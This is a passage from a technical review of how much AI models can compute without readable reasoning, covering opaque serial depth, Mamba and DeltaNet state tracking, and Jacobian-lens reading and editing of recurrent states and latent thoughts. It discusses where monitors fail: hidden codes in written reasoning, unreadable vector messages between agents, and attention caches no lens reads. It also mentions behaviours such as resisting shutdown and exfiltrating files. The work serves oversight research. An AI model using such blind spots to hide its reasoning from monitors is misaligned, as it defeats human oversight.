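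Merrill and colleagues prove the limit by showing that constant-depth circuits can simulate Mamba if their gates can count any number of inputs. Such circuits solve the class of problems called TC⁰, which also contains everything a transformer can do in one forward pass. Tracking shuffles of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. If the two classes differ, as most theorists believe, no Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can track arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles. Adding layers lets a model handle longer sequences.

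They also trained models on three tasks that each had 60 possible states. The hardest was tracking a restricted set of shuffles of five objects. The middle task also depends on order but lies within TC⁰, and the easiest was addition on a 60-hour clock, where order doesn't matter. A single layer of an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network learned all three at every length tested. Transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer on both tasks where order matters, but not on the clock task. Since this happened even on the task within TC⁰, the proof doesn't account for all of the difficulty, and some of it may come from training. On the tasks where order matters, Mamba never needed more layers than transformers and often needed fewer.

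This weakness is useful for oversight because a model that can't track a long series of changes internally has to write down intermediate results as it goes, and a monitor can read them. Mamba's recurrent state gives it no clear advantage over a transformer in this kind of hidden reasoning.

### How later recurrent layers track more

Delta-rule layers can mix the places in their state. Before each write, DeltaNet multiplies the state by I − βkkᵀ, where k is the key and β is the write strength. This leaves everything perpendicular to the key unchanged and multiplies the part along the key by 1 − β. With β between 0 and 1, that part can shrink or disappear but can't change sign. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) explains that letting β go up to 2, which widens the range of 1 − β from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], makes it possible to track shuffles.

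For example, a layer might have a state of two numbers, (5, 7), and the key (1, −1)/√2. If the layer writes nothing new, β = 2 swaps the two entries, giving (7, 5). With β = 1, the state becomes (6, 6), and no later step can recover which number came first. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the same intuition and reports that these richer updates clearly beat transformers on tests of shuffling, although their fixed-size state still limits recall.

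Reshuffling five objects can take four swaps. DeltaProduct, a later design, handles this by applying several updates per token. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), products of such updates can learn any task that a finite-state machine can do. The paper is about models that mix DeltaNet with attention and therefore need less written reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read.

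Mamba-3 can solve the odd-or-even problem by rotating its state, but two rotations in the same plane give the same result in either order. By the reasoning that applies to Mamba, rotation alone shouldn't let Mamba-3 track long shuffles.

These extra abilities require little added depth. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that DeltaNet and a similar design, RWKV-7, can multiply long series of 3 × 3 matrices, which Mamba and transformers are thought to be unable to do. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, they estimate that running such layers in parallel takes at most about three times as long as running circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length. In their experiments, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 learned the matrix task almost perfectly, while transformers and Mamba did much worse.

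Nonlinear recurrent networks could still do more. The same researchers trained models to follow paths through graphs of up to 100 points and tested them on graphs of up to 300. Only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed almost perfect on the larger graphs. In theory, if such a network's numbers have limited precision, a circuit whose depth grows with (log T)² could replace it. For the text lengths above, the circuit would need 256 to 400 levels, far fewer than one per token. But the known construction would be impossibly large for a real model with millions of numbers in its state, so it doesn't make these networks shallow in practice.

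### Redwood's rule for a readable step

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a more specific version of opaque serial depth, which first appeared on Redwood's blog in September 2026. They wanted developers to be able to calculate it before training a model, so they needed a definition of "readable" that doesn't require examining the trained model's reasoning.

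Under their rule, a step is readable if pretraining taught the model to produce text or other media that people understand at that point, and if later changes haven't added outputs that people can't understand. The rule also forbids retraining the model to use its tokens as a code for something else, such as its own activations. It allows ordinary reinforcement learning, but not training that passes error signals backwards through the tokens, because that could reshape them into whatever form best suits the next step.

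| Design | Depth under this rule |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning of any length | One forward pass |
| Mamba | Moderately more than a comparable transformer |
| DeltaNet and Kimi K3 | Moderately more, with a larger overhead than Mamba |
| k loops of the whole network, separate caches | k forward passes |
| Looped model with a cache shared across loops | Grows with the number of tokens |
| n latent thoughts, or n abstract tokens | n forward passes |

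A group of agents that exchange ordinary text has no more depth than its deepest member. If the agents exchange vectors instead, the group's depth is that of the longest chain of vectors passed between them.

The two research teams disagree about some designs, such as one that feeds back a weighted mixture of several likely tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are inclined to call the mixture readable, partly because other researchers found that only a few of the possible reasoning paths matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues call it unreadable because such mixtures did not appear in pretraining. The same model could therefore have a depth of one forward pass or a thousand, depending on which team's rule we use.

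### Working out the numbers

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L(4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the residual stream and S is the length of the text, with each logarithm rounded up. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Four of the sums in each layer grow with the width and one grows with the text, while the 17 covers smaller sums and operations on single numbers.

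In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, processing a text of 8,192 tokens, each layer has a depth of 48 + 13 + 17 = 78, since log₂ 4,096 = 12 and log₂ 8,192 = 13. One forward pass therefore has a depth of 32 × 78 = 2,496. Doubling the length of the text would add only 32 to this depth.

| Version of the same model | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 1 × 2,496 | 2,496 |
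| Four loops of all layers | 4 × 2,496 | 9,984 |
| 1,000 latent thoughts | 1,000 × 2,496 | 2,496,000 |

Four loops are a large change by the standards of ordinary transformers. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth would grow by about 22% a year if recent trends continued, so it would take about seven years to quadruple. But the looped model is still below 17,000, which no open model with ordinary written reasoning exceeds. The latent-reasoning model reaches nearly 150 times that figure.

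Sharing a cache between loops removes this limit. With ten loops per token and a separate cache for each loop, the same model has a depth of 24,960, however much it writes. With five shared slots, the path of about 500 loops over 100 tokens described earlier would have a depth of about 1.25 million, and 1,000 tokens would allow 12.5 million. A developer who reports only the number of loops per token would leave out whether the loops share a cache, which matters most here.

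A similar estimate shows why recurrent layers add only moderately to depth. For 8,192 tokens, combining the updates in a tree takes 13 levels. In Mamba, each level takes one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 26 steps. A delta-rule layer multiplies whole matrices, and if these are 128 × 128, each level takes about eight steps, for a total of about 104. That is more than the 78 for a complete transformer layer but far fewer than 8,192 separate steps, and a more efficient arrangement might reduce it.

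Depth figures from the two papers are in different units. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen's method gives 4,490 and Sheffield's gives 1,954. Sheffield and colleagues let one gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so a single gate can do several operations in a row or handle two 16-bit numbers at once. Their short formula gives 1,976, close to the 1,954 from their detailed count. Comparing the 4,490 with the 2,496 above would wrongly suggest that a one-billion-parameter Gemma is deeper than a much larger 32-layer model. Depths are comparable only within one method, and ratios are safer than raw figures.

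### Where depth is misleading

Low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, garbled text still counts as readable if it became garbled during ordinary training. If reinforcement learning led a model to use the add-ten code that Levy and colleagues imagined, its measured depth would not change.

The rule deliberately doesn't require clear English, because that would give developers a reason to train the reasoning to look clear, which could make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Under such a requirement, developers also couldn't know a model's depth until they had finished training it. As a separate check, Sheffield and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the reasoning as the model works. If the model performs just as well with reworded steps, it probably doesn't depend on a code hidden in the original wording,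 though it could still use hidden reasoning on rare occasions without affecting its average score.

A high depth can also come from harmless arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, scores far higher than similar transformers because each of its 61 layers runs a repetitive normalisation procedure twice. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. But the procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call the score a flaw in their definition and would make an exception for such cases. They find Kimi K3 harder to judge. Its recurrent layers make it deeper than a normal transformer of its size, which concerns them somewhat, but less than if the extra depth came from stacking more layers.

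Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. A thousand agents exchanging vectors could do far more unreadable computation than one agent, even if the longest chain of computation is similar in both cases. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose also tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

### What models can do without writing

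Tests that exclude written reasoning show how much of its available depth a model uses. When Redwood Research made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems immediately, its accuracy was 45%. Accuracy rose to 51% when the researchers put meaningless filler, such as a list of counting numbers, before the answer. Models released before 2024 had shown no such gain.

In an ordinary transformer, filler tokens can't lengthen the longest chain of unwritten steps, because results still only move up through the layers. They do give the model more positions at which to work in parallel. The experiment shows that a token can help with a calculation without describing it, so a monitor can't rely on the tokens before an answer to describe the reasoning behind it, even if there are 500 of them.

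Subramani compared Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions that require several facts in a row. The hardest version of one question starts with the city where Albert Einstein was born. The model has to find the longest river through that city, the capital farthest downstream on the river, and the inventor that capital's airport is named after. It then has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Easier versions supply some of the intermediate answers.

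| The question starts from | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city, not named | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, each run at least 20 times per model. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, and some questions may have shortcuts that skip a step. But Astra's accuracy fell when it had more to work out, as we would expect if it was going through the steps.

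The size of the improvement is surprising because OpenAI says that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani suspects that Astra is looped, which OpenAI has not confirmed. An ordinary transformer can't retrieve a fact stored in its early layers once the computation has moved past them, but a looped model can look it up on the next pass. If that explains the results, a looped model could answer longer chains of questions than an ordinary transformer with the same measured depth when neither writes out intermediate steps.

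## Reading and editing the recurrent state of Mamba models

A monitor can use a recurrent state only if someone can work out what its numbers mean. Researchers began with methods that were built for transformers and read the residual stream. They later adapted one of these methods to the recurrent state.

### Early tests with transformer methods

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried several of these methods on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent design. To steer a model, they averaged its internal vectors over answers that showed a behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and subtracted the average over answers that did not. They added the difference to the residual stream as the model ran. In Mamba, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points and had almost no effect on sycophancy.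 A transformer of similar size responded slightly more.

Steering through the recurrent state also worked. Combining the two kinds of steering had a slightly larger effect than either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. An edit to the state can last because the model carries the state forward. The researchers took the difference between RWKV's states for "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it to the model's state at one token, just before the answer began. The model then answered in French with a story about dogs.

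They also fine-tuned Mamba to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions from Alice's prompts and tested them on hard questions from Bob's, to see whether the correct answer was still detectable inside a model that was giving the wrong one. Their best probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the similar transformer and 50% for guessing. It did no better than guessing on two kinds of arithmetic. On one, the model itself was only slightly better than chance even in Alice's prompts, but on the other, the model did much better than the probe.

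The probes read the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues edited the recurrent state but left reading it to future work.

Some later editing work does not target particular concepts. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations by a fixed factor and raised benchmark scores by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models. This makes a model more capable but doesn't show an overseer what the model is representing.

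### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens for transformers. Its Jacobian is a table in which each entry measures how much one number at the final layer changes when one number at an earlier layer changes slightly. For a model with a width of 2,560, each layer's table has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns.

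Gurnee and colleagues calculate these tables for 1,000 texts, including effects on later tokens as well as the current one, and average them into a single matrix J for each layer. To read a vector h, they compute

scores = W · norm(Jh)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before its output and W is its usual conversion to vocabulary scores. The highest-scoring words are those that h would, on average across texts, make the model more likely to write now or later.

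Because the lens averages effects across texts, it can miss effects that cancel out. Suppose raising one number in h pushes the final layer towards "spider" by 2 in one text and by 1 in another. The average is 1.5, so the lens shows "spider" when that number is high. If raising another number pushes the final layer towards "spider" by 3 in one text and away from it by 3 in another, the average is zero. The lens then misses that number, even though the model uses it in both texts.

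*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* derives this preference for directions whose effects stay consistent across tokens and contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the signal is concentrated in short-range effects and a small number of concepts. Wang and Reid compared Jacobians from 200 texts in Mamba-2's residual stream, using a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.03 at the first layer, 0.16 halfway through and 0.54 near the end, so averaging the Jacobians over texts leaves out much of what the early layers do in any one text.

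The lens did find concepts that Anthropic's Claude models use. When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider". Replacing the spider direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 such questions, and the answer matched the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

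Other computations don't depend on what the lens shows. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model that had read a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It must have been using information about the language that the edit did not change.

### Extending the lens to the state

In September 2026, Wang and Reid fitted Jacobian lenses to the recurrent states of Mamba-1 2.8B, Mamba-2 2.7B and both the standard and multi-write versions of Mamba-3 1.5B. They included the transformer Pythia-2.8B for comparison and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 as a hybrid.

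A state lens works like the original lens, but it starts from the state s instead of the residual vector h. It is much larger because s is much larger than h. The state of one Mamba-2 layer has 655,360 numbers, so a map from it to the 2,560 numbers of the final layer has about 1.7 billion entries, more than half the model's parameter count.

A number in the state can affect the text through the layer's output at the current token, or it can stay in the state until a later token reads it. The full-path lens includes both effects. The readout-only lens includes only the current output and whatever the rest of the model does with it. In symbols,

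J_full = average of ∂Z/∂sₜ

J_read = average of (∂Z/∂yₜ)Cₜ

where Z is the sum of the final-layer vectors at the current and later tokens, yₜ is the recurrent layer's output, and Cₜ holds the readout weights from the Mamba update.

For example, a channel's state might have two entries, with readout weights (1, 0) at this token and (0, 1) at the next. The second entry doesn't affect the current output, but if half of its content survives to the next token, it will affect that token's output with a weight of 0.5. If each unit of output moves the final layer by one unit, the readout-only weights are (1, 0) and the full-path weights, counting these two tokens, are (1, 0.5). The full-path lens should therefore be better at showing information that the model has stored but isn't yet using. In practice, neither version was always better, and they recovered almost the same number of words from lists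 given to Mamba-1.

Wang and Reid followed the original recipe of 1,000 prompts, which they took from Wikipedia articles and cut to 128 tokens. Fitting needs no concept labels, so the lens can show words that nobody trained it to look for. But because the prompts are short, the full-path lens was fitted on effects measured across only about a hundred tokens, while an agent's session can run for many thousands.

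### What the lens recovers from Mamba-2

Wang and Reid tested the lenses on 551 prompts from six task families: multihop questions, multilingual mapping, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, word association and typo correction. Each prompt has at least one known intermediate concept. They recorded each concept's best rank at any layer and converted it to a score between 0 and 1. A concept scores 1 if its best rank is first, about 0.5 if it is tenth, and 0 if it never reaches the top hundred. The score measures whether the lens recovers the concept, regardless of whether the model answers correctly.

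| Mamba-2 task | Residual stream | State | Both | State, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The last column is a control in which the researchers shuffled the state's numbers into a fixed wrong order before applying the full-path lens. Scores fell sharply on most tasks, so the lens was decoding structure in the state rather than producing plausible words from any large set of numbers. Adding a shuffled state to the residual readout also lowered the multihop score from 0.475 to 0.431. The poetry results are weak because the real state scored only 0.05 higher than the shuffled one.

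The table overstates the state's advantage on arithmetic. The older logit lens, which needs no fitting, scored 0.647 on order of operations from the same residual stream, compared with 0.460 for the Jacobian lens. It also beat the Jacobian lens on multilingual prompts. The state still beat both residual readouts on every task, but on order of operations it led the logit lens by only 0.148, compared with 0.335 for the Jacobian lens.

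Combining the two readouts helped on five of the six tasks, which suggests that the state and the residual stream contain different information. The scores above come from scaling the readouts to equal length before adding them. Adding them without scaling beat the state alone on only two tasks.

Results for the other recurrent models were similar but less consistent. The best state lens for each task beat the residual Jacobian lens on five tasks for Mamba-1 and standard Mamba-3, and on four for the multi-write version. Choosing the best state lens for each task slightly favours the state in this comparison.

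Monitoring a model in practice would be harder than this test, because the researchers knew which concept they were looking for and could use its best result from any of 63 layers. A monitor that looked at the top five words in each layer would have to check up to 315 words at every token, with no indication of which ones were important.

### Concepts that persist in the state

On the Space Needle prompt, both lenses recover "Seattle" when Mamba-2 reaches the end of "Needle". The state lens at layer 28 then ranks Seattle first until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle drops out of the top hundred at every layer while the model reads "its northern border", so a monitor reading only the residual stream at that point would have missed it. Seattle returns to first place there at the last token.

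Even so, the trace doesn't prove that the model used Seattle. The model could have linked the Space Needle directly to Washington state, which borders Canada.

A question about the emerald, May's birthstone, produced the opposite pattern. "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the state lens's top hundred, and Mamba-2 correctly answered 5, the month's number. Wang and Reid picked both examples by hand, so we can't infer from them how often either pattern occurs.

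As a broader measure, the researchers had each model read lists of 80 words and, after each word, counted how many earlier words were in the lens's top five at any layer. The table gives the average over the last quarter of each list.

| Model | What the lens read | Earlier words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | State | 7.5 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | State | 6.7 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | State | 5.9 |
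| Nemotron 3.5 | State | 3.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Residual stream | 2.1 |

The residual lens doesn't read the KV cache, where a transformer keeps earlier words, so the comparison with Pythia is not a fair test of memory. The count for Mamba-2 also fell from 6.7 to 3.1 when the researchers read only 23 of its layers instead of 63. A more sensitive method, which breaks the readout into a small set of word directions, found about 18.6 words in Mamba-2.

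These counts are therefore minimums. Hossain and colleagues' trained decoder rebuilt much longer stretches of ordinary text from smaller Mamba states. The saved results don't record which words the lens recovered, so they can't show whether it mostly recovered the most recent ones.

### Whether edits change what the model says

To test whether these concepts affect the output, Wang and Reid replaced one word's direction with another's throughout the prompt, in the middle half of the layers. The method from the Claude experiments swaps the amounts of the two directions, so a vector with 3 units of "Canada" and 1 of "Brazil" ends up with 1 of "Canada" and 3 of "Brazil". But amounts can be negative, and swapping −2 units of "Canada" with 1 of "Brazil" leaves the vector with −2 units of "Brazil", which moves it away from the intended word.

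Their alternative, sign-guarded steering, always pushes towards the replacement:

x′ = x + |x·a|(b − a)

Here x is the original vector or state, a is the direction for the old word and b is the direction for the new one. If the two directions are perpendicular, the example with −2 and 1 becomes −4 and 3, so the amount of Brazil rises.

In the simplest test, the researchers prompted the model to name something in a category, such as a country. They chose a country outside the model's ten most likely answers and checked whether the edit brought it into the top five.

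| Edit to Mamba-2 | New word in the top five, out of 335 |
|---|---|
| Exchange, state and residual stream | 114 |
| Guarded, state and residual stream | 333 |
| Exchange, state only | 1 |
| Guarded, state only | 258 |
| Guarded, state only, direction reversed | 0 |

Random state edits of the same size also produced no successes. The effect of the state edit therefore depends on the direction the lens supplies, and the state can influence what the model writes. However, the guarded method sometimes makes larger changes than the exchange, so its higher success rate doesn't show that it is more efficient.

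Combining edits can also work worse than either edit alone. In one Mamba-1 trial, a guarded edit to the residual stream ranked "Brazil" first, and an edit to the recurrent state ranked it second. With both edits, "Brazil" fell to 11,560th and the model's top prediction was the fragment "b".

### Why a successful edit may not change the reasoning

In the two-hop test, the edit replaces an unstated intermediate concept with a new one, such as Mexico. To pass, the model has to give the answer that follows from the new concept, not just say "Mexico". Guarded steering rarely achieved this.

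| Results out of 90 | Correct before editing | Requested answer, state edit | Requested answer, both edits | Named the new concept instead, both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 2 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 27 | 16 | 0 | 74 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 49 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

When an edit failed, the model usually named the new concept instead of answering the question. On a question about Einstein's first name, the researchers replaced Einstein with Newton. After the edit, the correct answer was "Isaac", but all four models wrote "Newton". The edit seems to have made "Newton" so likely that it displaced the answer, though Wang and Reid say they can't identify the mechanism from their data.

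Mamba-3 did better with the state edit alone. It gave the requested answer in 16 trials, one of which had already met the criterion before the edit. With the residual stream also edited, it never gave the requested answer, and in 11 of those 16 trials it named the new concept instead. So at least one recurrent model can use an edited state in its reasoning, but an additional edit elsewhere can prevent it from giving the requested answer.

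These failures don't show that recurrent states are unusually hard to edit, because Pythia, the small transformer, gave the requested answer in only 5 of 90 trials with the exchange method and 2 with the guarded one. Apart from Nemotron, the models also answered fewer than a third of the original questions correctly, and even a model that answers correctly about Einstein may not know the corresponding fact about Newton. Qwen3.6-27B, the transformer baseline in Wang and Reid's *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, gave the requested answer in 47 of 90 trials with an earlier, unguarded edit. With a similar edit, Nemotron did so in 31 trials when the researchers changed its residual stream and in none when they changed its state. Larger or more capable models may respond better to edits, but this comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effects of training and architecture.

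Deleting concepts from Mamba-2's state gives more reason to doubt that the model was using them. For each token and each layer in the middle half of the model, the researchers removed up to ten word directions that best described the state. All 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct. When they did the same to the residual stream, only 22 of the 37 stayed correct. The state gave a better readout than the residual stream, but the model could still answer correctly without the concepts found there, perhaps because other parts of the network carried the same information.

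Mamba's state can still play a causal role. Yarden and colleagues made retrieval succeed or fail by changing how strongly ten tokens wrote to the state. Their intervention controlled how well the state retained information the model had just read, whereas a lens edit is meant to replace one concept with another using directions averaged over many texts. Replacing a concept is harder, and some concepts that a monitor can read may not be editable.

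### What injected concepts show

Wang and Reid also tested whether the models could report a word inserted into them. They told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. While the model read the question, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning", at eight times the average size of the activations. They then supplied the beginning of the answer, which already stated that the model had detected a thought, and checked whether the model ranked the injected word as the most likely to come next.

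| Injected word was the top choice | Injected into the state | Injected into the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 | 4 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 49 of 101 | 6 of 101 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 93 of 99 | 0 of 99 |

Without the injection, "lightning" ranked 18,967th in Mamba-3 and 25,338th in Nemotron. With the injection, it ranked first in both. Information injected into the state during the question therefore reached the answer several tokens later. In these two models, editing the state achieved this much more reliably than the same kind of edit to the residual stream.

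The test doesn't show that either model detected the injection, because the researchers wrote the "yes" themselves and the model only had to supply a word. It also doesn't show that a model can report what its state contains in normal use, since the injected signal was large and came from outside. A developer could use the test to check that a state direction affects the output, but it isn't enough evidence to rely on a model's own account of its state.

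### Why another study found almost nothing in the state

In *Lost in State Space* (May 2026), Wagh and Singh tested whether Mamba's state could serve as a ready-made summary of a sentence, with much less encouraging results. They ran sentences through Mamba-130M, took the final state and averaged the 16 numbers in each channel into one. The resulting vectors were almost parallel, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999 (an angle of less than one degree). The vectors for sentences about cats and quantum mechanics differed only in the third or fourth decimal place.

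They then trained small classifiers on these vectors. The grammar score below is the correlation between the classifiers' predictions and the labels. A score of zero is no better than always giving the same answer.

| Input to the classifier | Sentiment accuracy | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M, final state | 79.0% | 0.000 |
| Mamba-130M, average of token outputs | 84.4% | 0.253 |
| RoBERTa, average of token outputs | 87.7% | 0.475 |

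On the grammar test, the classifier that used the state labelled all 1,043 sentences acceptable, including 322 that were not. Wagh and Singh attribute this to the nearly parallel vectors, which gave the classifier almost the same input for every sentence. They suggest that Mamba's learned weights push every sentence's state in the same direction, but they did not test this.

Their own results count against part of this explanation. The same kind of state vector gave 79% accuracy on sentiment, where guessing would get about half right, so the vectors were not effectively constant. On a set of sentence pairs, the outputs Mamba produced every 32 tokens were even closer to parallel than the final states (0.9999 compared with 0.9992), yet a classifier trained on outputs of that kind scored 0.246 on grammar.

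Nearly parallel vectors can still carry information. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but subtracting their average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. A classifier may struggle to learn from such small differences unless the average is subtracted first. Wagh and Singh mention such corrections but leave them to future work.

Model size probably isn't the main reason the two studies disagree. Wang and Reid's Mamba models had 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, at least eleven times as many as Mamba-130M. But Hossain and colleagues rebuilt most of the wording of 128-token passages from the state of a Mamba-1 model with 130 million parameters, so the state of a model that small can hold plenty of detail about a text.

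The readout method is a more likely cause, because averaging 16 numbers into one discards most of the state and can cancel out values with opposite signs. The Jacobian lens uses every number and weights it by its effect on the output. Yarden and colleagues' probes of larger Mamba-2 models suggest that using every number may be enough, even without a lens.

The task probably matters too. The Jacobian lens is built to find particular words, which is very different from deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. Even Mamba-130M's ordinary outputs did poorly on grammar, scoring about half as high as RoBERTa.

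No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations. Applying a state lens and a full-state probe to Mamba-130M on Wagh and Singh's tasks would show how much the results depend on the readout. Until then, a failed probe on a raw state is weak evidence that the state lacks the information.

### What remains untested

The pure Mamba models in Wang and Reid's study are small and trained only to predict text. Nemotron 3.5 has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token, but adding the state to the residual readout helped on only four of the six tasks. None of the models has the delta-rule layers found in Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed questions that work on transformers had not addressed, including how recurrent states store information and how to trace causes from one state update to the next.

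The tests also cover only concepts that fit in a single token. A monitor might need to find a full name, an account number or a plan such as copying files to an outside server, each of which takes several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe ways to extend the lens to longer words and phrases, but Wang and Reid did not test these methods on recurrent states.

For hybrid models, the largest gap is the attention cache, which neither lens reads. The cache may still hold a concept that is missing from both readouts, and the model can retrieve it at a later token.

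## Reading and editing latent thoughts

Latent thoughts are easier to study than Mamba's recurrent state in one way. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, so researchers know which steps the thoughts should contain and can look for them. In several recent experiments, however, a step that researchers could read in the thoughts had no effect on the answer.

### Recovering a known solution

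*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2-1B. Each model had six latent thoughts and was trained on a single task, either maths word problems or one of two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA.

The first test was whether the models needed the latent thoughts. Inserting the end-of-thought marker early forced the model to answer. On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent thoughts as with all six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47–98% of it.

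This casts doubt on the suggestion by Hao and colleagues, in the Coconut paper, that latent thoughts explore several paths through a puzzle at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent thoughts. On the puzzles, the Coconut models did equally well with latent thoughts and with immediate answers, and the CODI models' scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Coconut's earlier advantage over models that answer immediately therefore probably came from training on worked solutions. The models could still be searching for a path while they read the question.

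The models needed their latent thoughts on the maths problems, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched those thoughts for the correct solution. They applied the logit lens to each thought and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. She therefore spends 10 × 3 = 30 minutes on crosswords and 5 × 8 = 40 on sudokus, for a total of 30 + 40 = 70. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, 3 and 10 were among the top three tokens at one position, and 30 was the top token at the next. Two positions later the lens showed 5 and 8, followed by 40 and then 70.

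A program searched the test set for such traces. It worked backwards from the answer and required each step's inputs to appear in the question or the thoughts before that step's result.

| Solution the program looked for | How often it found the whole solution |
|---|---|
| Correct solution, model answered correctly (GPT-2 Coconut) | 93% |
| Correct solution, model answered correctly (other three models) | 65–71% |
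| Correct solution, model answered wrongly | 24–36% |
| Best of five solutions to unrelated problems | 2–8% |

The last row shows that ten tokens per thought are too few to match an arbitrary solution. But the program relied heavily on the question for inputs. When it had to find them in the thoughts, the rate fell to 65% for the GPT-2 Coconut model and to 8–17% for the other three. Those three mostly encode results, and a reader has to work out which calculation produced each one.

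### Recovering an unknown solution

A monitor usually doesn't know the solution in advance. For this case, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the highest-scoring whole number at each thought and listed the calculations that could have produced it. They then changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. For example, if Carmen solves 6 crosswords instead of 3, the decoded 30 should become 60.

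They ran three such checks per step on 460 problems. When the GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly, they could verify a full trace 93% of the time if each step had to pass one check, and 67% of the time if it had to pass all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower, so a missing trace could suggest that an answer is wrong.

These checks show that a decoded number depends on the right inputs, which the lens alone can't show. They don't show that the answer depends on the decoded number, because changing the question changes everything the model computes from it. They also work only if the numbers in the problem all differ from one another and each fits in one token.

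Developers could instead train latent thoughts to be translatable into text. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a model with a text decoder for its latent thoughts. The decoder recovered every intermediate result in order on about half of the questions, more often than the logit lens did for any of the comparison models. On pairs of questions that differed in one intermediate value, the decoded text usually contained the new value, and the model's answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in the comparison models.

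### Comparing thoughts with written steps

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared latent thoughts with the internal vectors of a model that writes out the same steps. A linear map could approximately convert one into the other, raising their cosine similarity by 0.61. When they converted the thoughts directly into words, the top word matched the written step 38% of the time.

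The results don't quite support Chang and colleagues' conclusion that the thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of the written steps. The translation's top word is wrong 62% of the time, so it would be a poor record for an overseer. Both sets of vectors also come from the same problem, so the map may partly match general information about the problem rather than particular steps.

They also edited the thoughts and counted how many answers changed.

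| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought towards an answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early thought to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Insert the latent thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
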